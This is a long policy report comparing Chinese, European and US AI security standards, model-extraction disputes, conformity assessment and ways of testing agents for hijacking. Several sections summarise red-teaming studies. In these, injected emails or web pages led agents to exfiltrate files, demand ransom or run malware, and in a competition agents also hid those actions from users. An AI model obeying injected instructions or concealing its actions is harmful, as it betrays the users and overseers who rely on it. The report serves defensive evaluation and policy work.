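The class nearest to distillation in the 2025 taxonomy is model extraction (NISTAML.031), in which an attacker sends queries to learn a model's architecture or parameters, the numbers set during training. NIST (2025) lists it as a privacy attack because the owner loses confidential information about the model. The taxonomy cites research showing that exact extraction is impossible, though an attacker may build a model that performs about as well. Building such a model is closer to distillation, which copies skills rather than parameters. However, the index lists model extraction only under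 predictive AI, not generative AI.

Calling model extraction a privacy attack also does not help in choosing a defence. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a model reveals about any one record in its training data, is among the strongest defences against other privacy attacks. But NIST notes that it gives no guarantee against extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

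OWASP's first LLM list, in 2023, had an entry for model theft. Since 2025, model theft has been part of the entry for Unbounded Consumption. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* explains that cloning a model, crashing a service and running up its owner's bill all depend on the same vulnerability, that users can make excessive and uncontrolled requests. The entry lists "functional model replication", in which an attacker trains another model on the target's output. It recommends defences that include limiting each user's requests, watermarking output and monitoring for unusual use. Model theft is still not among the ten headings of the 2026 list, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

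A month after that list came out, American agencies gave model copying much more prominence. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many providers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions. If so, limiting each user's requests would be a weak defence.

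The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns across providers and subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. A heavy user wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who called such claims "unfounded accusations or smears". A commerce ministry spokesperson objected to classifying distillation as an attack, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said the classification showed a double standard.

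The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate, but disagree about whether it becomes an attack when someone evades access limits and breaks terms of use. A breach of contract is not normally a cybersecurity incident, but using intermediaries to evade a ban looks more like one. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call the copying a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is more an economic concern than a security one.

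China's own documents cover some of the interests involved. TC260's first AI framework, published in 2024, listed the theft of a model's parameters, structure and functions among the inherent risks. GB/T 45654, a standard that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft, forbids companies to collect training data that others have expressly put off limits. Its examples are websites that ban automated collection and people who refuse to share personal information, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a rival model's answers.

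### From categories to priorities

The table shows where each scheme puts the four cases.

| Case | OWASP | NIST | ETSI and CEN-CENELEC | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Misinformation only | Misuse, if someone evades the owner's limits; content risks in a separate profile | No list of forbidden content | 31 risks in GB/T 45654 |
| Damage without an attacker | Rogue Agents, Excessive Agency | Outside the 2025 taxonomy, inside two 2026 documents | General duties in EN 304 223; outside the main purpose of prEN 18282 | Inside the AI framework |
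| Agent as a weapon | No entry on the agentic list | Separate draft guidelines (AI 800-1) | No category | Application risks in the AI framework |
| Copied model | Part of Unbounded Consumption | Model extraction, as a privacy attack | Partly inside confidentiality attacks in prEN 18282 | Inherent risks in the AI framework |

A common reading of such differences is that China focuses on content and state control, Europe on rights and product safety, and America on intruders. Evidence from each place supports this reading. China has numerical quotas for forbidden content, Europe ties its draft to a law on high-risk products, and NIST's main taxonomy starts with the attacker. China Media Project defends the Chinese part, concluding that China's first priority is political control.

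A body's list of threats would show its priorities only if the body were free to list whatever it liked and leave out what it cared about less, and none of these bodies is. They work under different mandates and write for different readers, and some of the documents are considerably older than others.

**Legal mandate.** NIST's request for information cites laws that let the agency support research on measurement, develop best practices and help industry improve product quality. NIST has no power to ban opinions expressed by a chatbot, and the American constitution would prevent the government from banning most of them. CEN and CENELEC took their five attacks and weaknesses from the AI Act. In China, the content list supports the government's 2023 measures on generative AI. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* examines an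 earlier draft and finds that TC260's prohibitions generally matched existing rules on online content.

This explanation only partly answers the common reading, because someone also chose the mandate. The Chinese government decided to control political content, as the content rules in its law clearly show. The length of TC260's list adds little to that legal evidence, and it is even weaker evidence of whether the engineers who wrote the list worry more about separatism or stolen data.

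Security practitioners decide most of the ranking on OWASP's LLM list, so it tends to contain problems that security teams can fix. Most of its readers build applications on models they don't own and so have no model to steal, which may be why OWASP could drop the separate entry on model theft without much loss. The September advisory was for the handful of companies that own the most advanced models, so the difference between the two documents doesn't show that Americans are unsure whether copying matters.

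In China, who drafts a standard explains less about which threats it covers. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency centre all helped draft GB/T 45654 and are now drafting the planned mandatory standard for agents. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists the topics proposed for that standard, which are mostly identity, permissions, tool calls and shutdown. Both standards have these drafters and the same government behind them, so the main difference is the product, since a public chatbot can do harm through the text it writes, while an agent can do harm through the actions it takes.

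Some of the differences between these documents reflect when they were written. CSET's translators trace GB/T 45654 to a technical document of February 2024, when most public AI services were chatbots. Comparing it with OWASP's agentic list of December 2025 therefore confuses differences between countries with differences between generations of technology. Similarly, ETSI's provisions don't address agents because they go back to the British code of January 2025, whereas the NCSC's advice of August 2026 is entirely about agents.

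China is still concerned with content as well as permissions. SESEC describes a second mandatory standard in preparation, which covers content safety and data security for AI services that imitate human companions. Working group leaders expect it to be approved in April 2027. The planned agent standard also includes protection of "inputs and outputs". Until TC260 publishes a draft, outsiders can't tell whether that means blocking injected instructions, forbidden opinions or both.

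A body may leave out a harm because another rule already covers it. For example, the EU has a separate law on content, the AI Act covers robustness in its own paragraph, and NIST covers misuse in separate guidelines. American companies can also sue over stolen trade secrets or a broken contract, which reduces the need for a technical standard on model copying. Comparing only one document from each region can therefore make a body seem indifferent to a harm that is covered elsewhere.

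The two sides' stated aims are also more alike than the common reading suggests. In its January request, NIST warned that security risks could slow the adoption of agents and hold back American competitiveness. According to Riggs and colleagues, respondents widely agreed that security concerns were a barrier to adoption. TC260 calls innovation its "first priority". Both bodies want wider use of agents, and both present security partly as a way to achieve it. NIST's request also mentions catastrophic harm to the public, including from chemical and biological weapons, so its concerns extend well beyond intruders.

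The most defensible part of the common reading is that the Chinese government treats political content as a matter of *anquan*, while American and European security standards do not. The rest is much weaker, because this difference doesn't imply that China cares less about hijacked agents, or that Europe and America care less about harmful output.

### Better evidence than a list

Enforcement records would show priorities better, because a regulator with limited staff has to choose which violations to pursue. Useful records would include the products that authorities refused to approve, their reasons, and the size of any penalties. In China, a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, so the reasons for rejected filings would be especially informative.

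CSET's translators doubt whether China can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, such as the consent rules for personal data in training, because competition among AI companies is intense. Product behaviour offers some indirect evidence of how the rules are applied. China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave official statements and no programmes, while Alibaba's recommended some and praised the government's work. This suggests that the political rules affect products but that companies apply them unevenly, though the test covered only three models and a few questions.

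Enforcement records are biased toward violations that are easy to detect. Any user can take a screenshot of a forbidden sentence, but an agent's excessive permissions usually go unnoticed until someone exploits them. A regulator could therefore punish many more content violations than permission failures even if it considered both equally serious.

Budgets and staffing would help correct for this. If an authority employed ten people to test agents' permissions and a hundred to review content, visibility alone would hardly explain the difference. The figures would have to cover other agencies too, since content review and cybersecurity may have different budgets. Deadlines can also indicate priorities. When the EU postponed the first high-risk duties under the AI Act by 16 months, it accepted a longer period without binding protection in return for more time to prepare, a choice that doesn't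 appear in the text of Article 15.

Incident reports show which harms occur, and mandatory reporting rules show which of them a government insists on knowing about. A ranking is not a reliable record of harm. In OWASP's 2026 data, votes and incident data differed more on misinformation than on any other entry, as Invicti points out. Public incident databases are also incomplete, because companies may not disclose failed attacks or embarrassing malfunctions.

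The clearest comparison would be between how a single authority enforces its different rules. Once the mandatory agent standard is in force, the Cyberspace Administration will have rules on both forbidden content and agents' permissions. If it removes products for giving forbidden answers but lets agents without a working shutdown function stay on sale, that will be much stronger evidence for the common reading than the list of 31 risks in GB/T 45654.

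## How a threat category becomes a test or a certificate

Before a threat category such as prompt injection is much use to a firm choosing an office agent, someone has to turn it into a requirement, test an agent against that requirement, and state the result in a form that others can rely on. Europe, China and the United States each have parts of this process, but as of early December 2026, none appeared to have an official certificate showing that an agent resists hijacking.

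### From a threat to a signed statement

CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* divides the work into selection, determination, review, decision and attestation. For the stolen contracts, an assessment might go like this:

1. **Selection.** The assessor decides to test the agent together with its mail tool, and writes 100 emails with hidden instructions.
2. **Determination.** The assessor sends the emails, and the agent forwards files in three cases.
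3. **Review.** The assessor considers whether 100 emails are enough, and whether they resemble what a real attacker would send.
4. **Decision.** The assessor compares three failures in 100 with the requirement.
5. **Attestation.** The assessor signs a statement that the agent does or does not conform.

The decision is simple only if the requirement contains a number. CEN notes that requirements can be as detailed as "at least 300 h watertight" or as general as "safe". Requirements on prompt injection are mostly general. For example, ETSI requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but does not specify the number of attacks or an acceptable failure rate. The assessor has to choose both, and those choices largely determine the result.

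### Europe: testing yourself or paying someone else

Under EN 304 223, developers must test everything they release, and operators must test a system before deploying it. ETSI recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1). A firm could therefore meet the testing requirement by having its own IT staff try ten well-known injections, or by hiring specialists for a month.

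TS 104 216 should narrow that range. ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, that TS 104 216 was still in development. If it specifies what evidence each provision needs, assessors will at least begin with the same evidence requirements.

The AI Act has its own procedures for high-risk systems, mainly in Article 43. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. Under the other procedure, a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has approved) examines both and issues a certificate. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists both CV-sorting software and remote biometric identification as high-risk, but their providers follow different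 rules.

| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Agent that screens job applicants, and most other uses in Annex III | Internal control |
| Remote biometric identification | Provider's choice if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in a product with its own safety law, such as a lift | The procedure in that law |

No outside body has to check in advance whether the screening agent obeys commands hidden in CVs. The provider can run the tests, judge the results and sign the declaration itself, although the authorities may inspect the documents later. This is cheap and lets a provider retest quickly after a change, but the person who decides whether the tests were hard enough works for a company that wants to pass. A harmonised standard would limit that discretion. Until one exists, providers have to make their own case for compliance, helped by non-binding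 advice such as the guide from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

Outside assessment has problems too. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and Kuch question whether several of the procedures suit AI. They argue that because the Act relies on existing product laws, its risk classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. For example, a product law may require an outside body to assess a machine because it can crush a hand, rather than because a stranger's email can change what it does.

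### China: an assessment before use

TC260's voluntary practice guide includes an assessment before use, which in practice falls to whoever deploys the agent. A bank can assign this to a security team, but someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop may lack the skills to do it.

In China, a company offering a public chatbot tests its own model against the pass mark in GB/T 45654, and the Cyberspace Administration decides whether to accept the company's filing. There is no equivalent pass mark for hijacking.

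The planned mandatory standard for agents would keep products that fail it off the market, but it might not require outside testing. The authorities could accept a manufacturer's own results and inspect products later, or require a laboratory's approval before sale. China's Cybersecurity Law already takes the stricter approach to certain network equipment and security products, such as firewalls, which a qualified body must certify or test against mandatory national standards before sale. Extending that system to agents would require laboratories that can test them, and Wang Zhiwei's remarks on Framework 3.0 suggest that China was still short of regular professional testing in September 2026.

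### The United States: controls without a certificate

Federal agencies select security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue. Its companion, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess each control by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms. A senior official then decides whether the agency may operate the system and, if so, accepts the remaining risk.

For the control on least privilege, an assessor could check which folders the office agent's account can open. This evidence is useful, but the assessor can gather it without testing how the agent responds to a malicious email. An agent could therefore pass and still be easy to hijack, although the attacker would get only the files in those folders. The official's approval also covers only one system in one agency, with its own data and tolerance for risk, and isn't a general finding that the product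 is secure.

Private firms don't need such an approval, and they can't ask a supplier for a general federal certificate for agents because none exists. In January 2026, NIST was still asking how industry measures and improves the security of agents, MeriTalk reported. A supplier can seek a private assessment against requirements such as AIUC-1, but the buyer then has to judge how good that assessment is. The government has contributed to testing mainly by running experiments, which provide much better evidence about hijacking than a list of controls does.

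### From 11% to 81% with the same model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent that used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The team used AgentDojo, a free benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

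The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing hijacking attacks. CAISI's staff and specialists from Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for it. They developed these on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a victim's setup.

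The model was the same throughout, so the rise came entirely from better attacks. A certificate based on the old attacks would have badly overstated the agent's security, even though its results for those attacks were accurate.

CAISI also found that an average can hide the most important results. The average success rate was 57% across five of the attackers' tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. One task was to steal the five largest files in the user's cloud storage, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Stealing data succeeded less often than average, while running the malicious program had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks. A buyer would want separate results for those two tasks.

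### What happens when the attacker tries again

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, so a success rate for one try understates the risk. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance that one try fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

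chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of an attacker's emails has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. Cutting the success rate per email to 0.5% reduces this to 22%, but the attacker can get back to 92% by sending 500 emails instead of 50.

The formula can be far from the truth, as CAISI's own data show. When the team tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had the same independent 57% chance of success on each try, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%.

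The most likely reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. If one of ten tasks succeeds half the time and the other nine never succeed, the average for a single try is 5%. After 50 tries, the weak task has almost certainly succeeded, so the average is about 10%, not 92%. This is reassuring only if the attacker cannot choose the task, because an attacker who can will choose the weak one and probably succeed within a few emails.

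Independence can fail in other ways. A model that refuses an email once may refuse identical copies nearly every time, so resending it adds little. A firm may block the sender after the first suspicious message. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the next email, which raises *p* over successive tries. The formula is most useful as a warning about small percentages, and testers should measure the effect of 50 tries directly rather than calculate it.

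### A competition against 13 models

In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which analyses a much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once.

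The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or banking, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The attacker controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

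The results for the most and least resistant models depend a great deal on the measure.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Share of 2,679 proven attacks that succeeded when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

The scenario count excludes four scenarios from a preliminary round. Each proven attack had worked against at least one model during the competition. All these figures are correct, so a supplier could advertise that Claude Opus 4.5 resists 99.5% of attacks, and a rival could reply that attackers succeeded against it in a third of the scenarios.

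More capable models were not reliably more secure. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more for security than a model's general ability.

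Attacks that worked on strong models also tended to work on weak ones. The 44 attacks proven against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks proven against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. A tester who uses only attacks that work on weak models will therefore overestimate how secure a strong one is. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

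Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single exchange, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess, which is a good reason not to treat 8.5% as a forecast of actual thefts. But the average includes thousands of failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with a proven template could do considerably better than the average participant. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that participants weren't running out of ideas.

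Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the competition. Participants saw only random names for the models, which reduces the scope for favouritism. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a bigger problem for comparing the models.

### The same category, very different tests

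In January 2025, the best attack that a specialist team could write succeeded 81% of the time. In the 2026 paper, the most resistant model failed 0.5% of the time, averaged over everything that hundreds of people tried. Because the two rates measure different things, they don't show that agents became 160 times as secure.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its final answer met the other criteria, such as concealment, in only about half of those cases. A firm whose contracts go to a stranger suffers the same loss whether or not the agent mentions it, so a tester concerned with theft would report a rate close to 16%. The overall rate changes with which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging.

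A category name gives no information about any of these choices. Two suppliers could both report a test for indirect prompt injection under NIST's class or OWASP's ASI01 when one had sent old attacks once and the other had paid people to invent new ones for weeks. The stricter supplier would probably report the worse number. To compare them, a buyer would need to know at least:

- the exact version of the model, its tools and its permissions
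- who wrote the attacks, and whether they could adapt them to this agent
- the number of tries
- what counted as a success
- the results for each harmful task

Results also depend on whether the test covered a model or a product. The competition tested models without the filters and approved lists that a company like Microsoft puts around them. Those protections could make a product much safer than its model, though careless permissions could make it less safe. The 2026 paper therefore can't show whether a particular office agent is secure, but it could help a firm choose the model.

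### China Mobile's draft benchmark

Han and colleagues at China Mobile have proposed a way to score whole agents, including their memory, tools and connections. They submitted it in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the international body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF draft is a working document with no legal force. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months, in this case on 6 January 2027.

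The draft has 55 metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | 10 | Does the model still follow a safety rule placed in the middle of a very long text? |
| Interaction security | 14 | Does the agent obey instructions hidden in a web page? |
| Operational security | 9 | Does a remote shutdown leave any process running? |
| Basic security | 22 | Does a false memory from one session cause harm in the next? |

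Each metric is a pass rate, the number of test cases that the agent passes divided by the total. A case that gets no answer in time counts as a failure. The assessor takes a weighted average within each dimension, then a weighted average of the four dimension scores. An agent with 80 points or more is low risk, one with 60 to 80 is medium risk, and one below 60 is high risk and must go offline immediately.

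The draft draws on work from outside China. Han and colleagues call for simulated attacks covering all of OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and cite CAISI's hijacking experiment. Some metrics, such as a check that the company has filed its algorithm, fit Chinese practice better than others.

Averaging is the scheme's main weakness. Suppose an office agent passes 95% of the cases on 54 metrics but only 20% on the one for indirect injection. With equal weights, its overall score is about 94. Even if indirect injection gets half the weight within its dimension, the score is 86. Both scores are well above the low-risk line, even though the agent follows the instructions in four out of five malicious web pages.

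Han and colleagues partly prevent a high average score from hiding a serious defect, because they require a low-risk agent to be free of medium-risk and high-risk defects. But the high-risk level requires both a serious defect and a score below 60, so an agent with such a defect and a score of 94 fits none of the three levels. A simpler rule would let one serious failure override the average.

The metrics have no minimum number of test cases either. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of passing 20 independent cases in a row, but would almost never pass 200. Assessors can also adjust the weights to suit the type of agent and local regulations. This makes sense for a single firm, since a payment agent and a calendar agent have different risks, but scores of 82 and 78 from two assessors may differ because of the weights rather than the agents' security.

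### How long a pass can last

A pass can become outdated because the agent changes or because the attacks do. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the proven attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time, so a certificate for one version would not have been accurate for the other. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's results happened without any change to the model. By December 2026, developers had replaced many of the models in the competition, so its results were already partly out of date.

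Han and colleagues warn against treating a score as proof of absolute security or applying one version's score to a whole product line. They want anyone who publishes a score to describe the test conditions, and they recommend monthly or quarterly inspections even for low-risk agents. Gray Swan plans quarterly competitions with new scenarios and keeps some attacks secret so that developers can't train their models on the whole test.

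Official certificates can last much longer. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can be valid for up to four years for the uses in Annex III. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment, but a new attack does not count as a modification. For its own standard, ETSI recommends but does not require that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

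On 27 January 2026, ETSI (2026) also announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing, because it considers one-time audits no longer enough for systems that keep changing. Under the specification, companies turn legal requirements into measurements that software can check, then collect evidence automatically while the system runs. This should work well for detecting some failures, such as an agent gaining access to a new folder. Unless the software also checked each action, continuous auditing would be less dependable against the attacks in the competition, in which the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of trouble.

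How long a pass stays meaningful therefore depends on what the test covers. If software outside the model prevents the office agent from sending mail to anyone outside the firm, no new wording in an email can change that, so a test of the restriction remains informative until someone changes the software or its settings. The same is true of a shutdown button, or of a rule that each payment needs a fresh approval. But a 95% pass rate against hidden instructions measures one model against the attacks known on one day. A mandatory standard could reasonably set a fixed pass mark for restrictions and shutdown. For resistance to injection, it would make more sense to require regular tests with new attacks and publication of the dated results.

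Retesting works only if the operator knows that something has changed. A firm that rents its model over the internet may get a new version without noticing. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and versioned access (5.4.1-3), which would let the firm keep the tested version until the new one had passed. However, the firm would go without the new version's security improvements while the tests ran.

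## Whether one region's assurance could be accepted in another

A company that has paid for security tests in one region will want to use the evidence in another. How much it can reuse depends on which of the first region's terms, test methods, results and certificates the second accepts. As of early December 2026, Chinese, European and American bodies share some terms for attacks on agents, and a few common test methods are in draft. There appears to be no official arrangement for accepting another region's results or certificates on agent hijacking.

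### Four levels of acceptance

| Level | What it requires | Agent security, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Both regions use the same terms for the same attacks and systems | Partly in place |
| Shared test methods | Both follow the same procedure and count successes the same way | Drafts |
| Acceptance of test results | An authority relies on a foreign laboratory's results but makes its own decision | No official arrangement |
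| Acceptance of certificates | An authority also relies on the foreign decision | No official certificate to accept |

Suppose a laboratory in Munich sends an office agent 100 emails with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys five and is certified. A shared vocabulary lets an assessor in Shanghai know which attack the laboratory tried, and a shared method lets the assessor repeat the test and compare the numbers. Accepting the laboratory's results means relying on them without repeating the test. Accepting the certificate also means agreeing that five failures in 100 are few enough.

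Two careful laboratories using the same method would still get different results. If an agent obeys 5% of such emails and the results are independent, the number of failures in 100 tests has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. One laboratory could easily find three failures and another seven, so if the limit were five, the agent would pass at the first and fail at the second. An agreement to accept results therefore has to set a minimum number of tests and a tolerable difference between results, and laboratories should occasionally test the same agent to check that their results agree.

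### ISO/IEC: a common list and a certificate for companies

The main advance in vocabulary is ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard comes from the joint ISO and IEC committee on information security, whose secretariat is at Germany's DIN.

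According to the *ISO/IEC 27090* page on ISO27001security, a specialist website, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what damage it can do, and how to detect and limit it. An annex relates the attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets at risk, so readers who classify threats by stage or by asset can find them.

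The standard largely leaves out accidents, so it has few terms for describing an agent that deletes a database on its own. It is also guidance, and its advice on prompt injection does not specify how many emails a laboratory should send in a test. ISO27001security dates the start of work on the standard to 2022, before most companies were using agents.

A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI. Auditors check whether it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. Buyers in several regions can recognise the same certificate, which helps them judge whether a supplier is well run. Two suppliers with equally good procedures could still sell agents that differ greatly in how easily a stranger can hijack them.

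### ITU-T: a large programme with little American input

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a much larger programme on agents. Its standards arm, ITU-T, handles security in Study Group 17. ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the IETF, lists 25 projects on agents. The group started 17 of them at its June 2026 meeting and approved none there. The most advanced project, which covers security requirements for AI systems in general, had reached the formal stage before approval.

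Three of the projects, all from ITU-T, could supply common requirements and tests. *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025) covers threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025) would define measurements and tests for the same capabilities. *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* (2026) concerns agents like OpenClaw, which plan long tasks and extend their own skills.

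| Project | Planned completion | Supporting members |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and guidelines | March 2027 | China Mobile, China's industry ministry, vivo, ZTE |
| Evaluation methods | December 2027 | China Telecom, vivo, China Mobile, CAICT |
| Framework for autonomous agents | Late 2028 | China Telecom, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom, ETRI |

CAICT is the government institute that helped write the industry alliance's guide to OpenClaw. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, is the only supporter from outside China. ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2026) shows a similar pattern for the whole June meeting, which covered many security subjects besides AI. Of 221 contributions, about 78 came from South Korea, 73 from China and one from the United States.

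If these projects succeed, test methods that Chinese companies helped write could spread to many countries. American companies might ignore these methods because they had little part in writing them. The ITU cannot enforce its standards, so it depends on governments and industry to adopt them (The Next Web, 2026).

Work on vocabulary is further along than work on testing. ITU-T defines an agent as autonomous software that interprets goals and carries out actions, typically with a large language model. This definition, unlike the Chinese government's, does not require memory. A planned report on OpenClaw lists prompt injection, tool misuse, memory poisoning and privilege escalation, terms that OWASP's lists also use. ITU-T also asked the IETF to prepare a table by 31 August relating its work to the 25 projects. The table could prevent duplication, though it would have the same limits as any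 crosswalk between lists with different sorting rules.

A new ITU group on trust and identity for humans and agents planned to hold its first meeting in Paris in November. ITU-T names Debora Comparin of the French company Thales as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair. According to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*, the group will also work on security benchmarks and continuous assessment.

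### IETF: American and Chinese drafts on the same foundations

American companies are more active in the IETF, where work on agents concentrates on identity and permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) aims to reuse existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program have limited access to an account without knowing its password. Its authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. By 9 September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is not yet a standard.

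*Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a draft by authors at Huawei and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). No working group had adopted it by 21 October. Under the proposal, a trusted authority issues a credential to each agent after checking evidence such as a list of its components and an endorsement from its provider. Because of prompt injection, Ni and colleagues advise against giving agents direct access to passwords and other secrets. Agents get temporary tokens instead, so an attacker who tricks an agent gains less.

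Both drafts build on OAuth and on WIMSE, an IETF project on identity for software that runs across several systems. A mail server in Munich and an agent from Shanghai could therefore use the same kind of credential. But the server's owner would still have to decide whether to trust the Shanghai authority that issued the agent's credential. A valid credential also would not show whether the agent resists hidden instructions.

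### TC260's foreign members, Study Group 1 and the English edition

Foreign companies can also learn about Chinese requirements as members of TC260's Working Group 9. Their participation could help align vocabulary and tests, but membership does not oblige China to accept a member's test results from abroad.

TC260 set up Study Group 1 in spring 2026, with Lin Ning of CESI as chair. According to SESEC, the group will follow international cybersecurity standards, compare them with China's, and help China propose international standards of its own. The comparison could show companies where the requirements already agree. The proposals may matter more for acceptance, because other countries are more likely to recognise a Chinese test if it is already part of an international standard.

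China also plans an English edition of its mandatory agent standard, the only one of the 29 mandatory projects in 国家标准委's June notice with a planned English version. The three bodies drafting the Chinese text will translate it under the title *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*. The translation should make it easier for foreign developers to design for the Chinese market, especially if it clarifies which *anquan* requirements concern attacks and which concern content. But their products would still have to meet the standard in China.

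CESI takes part in nearly all of this. It is TC260's secretariat, chairs Study Group 1, and helps draft and translate the mandatory standard. One of its staff also co-wrote the Huawei draft. A few well-connected people could do much to keep the terms consistent, but the government would decide whether to recognise foreign certificates.

### Common Criteria: China shares the method but not the certificates

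The best precedent for accepting security certificates across borders is Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing products such as firewalls and smart cards. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* explains that a developer hires an accredited laboratory to test a product against a security specification. Members of the scheme's recognition arrangement then accept each other's certificates, so the developer does not need a new one in every country.

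The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries, and China is not among them. Eighteen members, including the United States, Germany and India, can issue certificates, while the other 18, including Britain, only accept them.

China nevertheless uses the same criteria. Code of China's *GB/T 18336.1-2024 Cybersecurity technology—Evaluation criteria for IT security*, a catalogue entry for a recommended standard, lists the standard's two parts on security requirements as identical to the 2022 international texts. The Chinese testing methodology is also identical to the international one. CCUF, an association of Common Criteria users, says China may use the international standards outside the arrangement. China already had an edition of the standard in 2015, so even using the same method for years does not automatically lead countries to accept each other's certificates.

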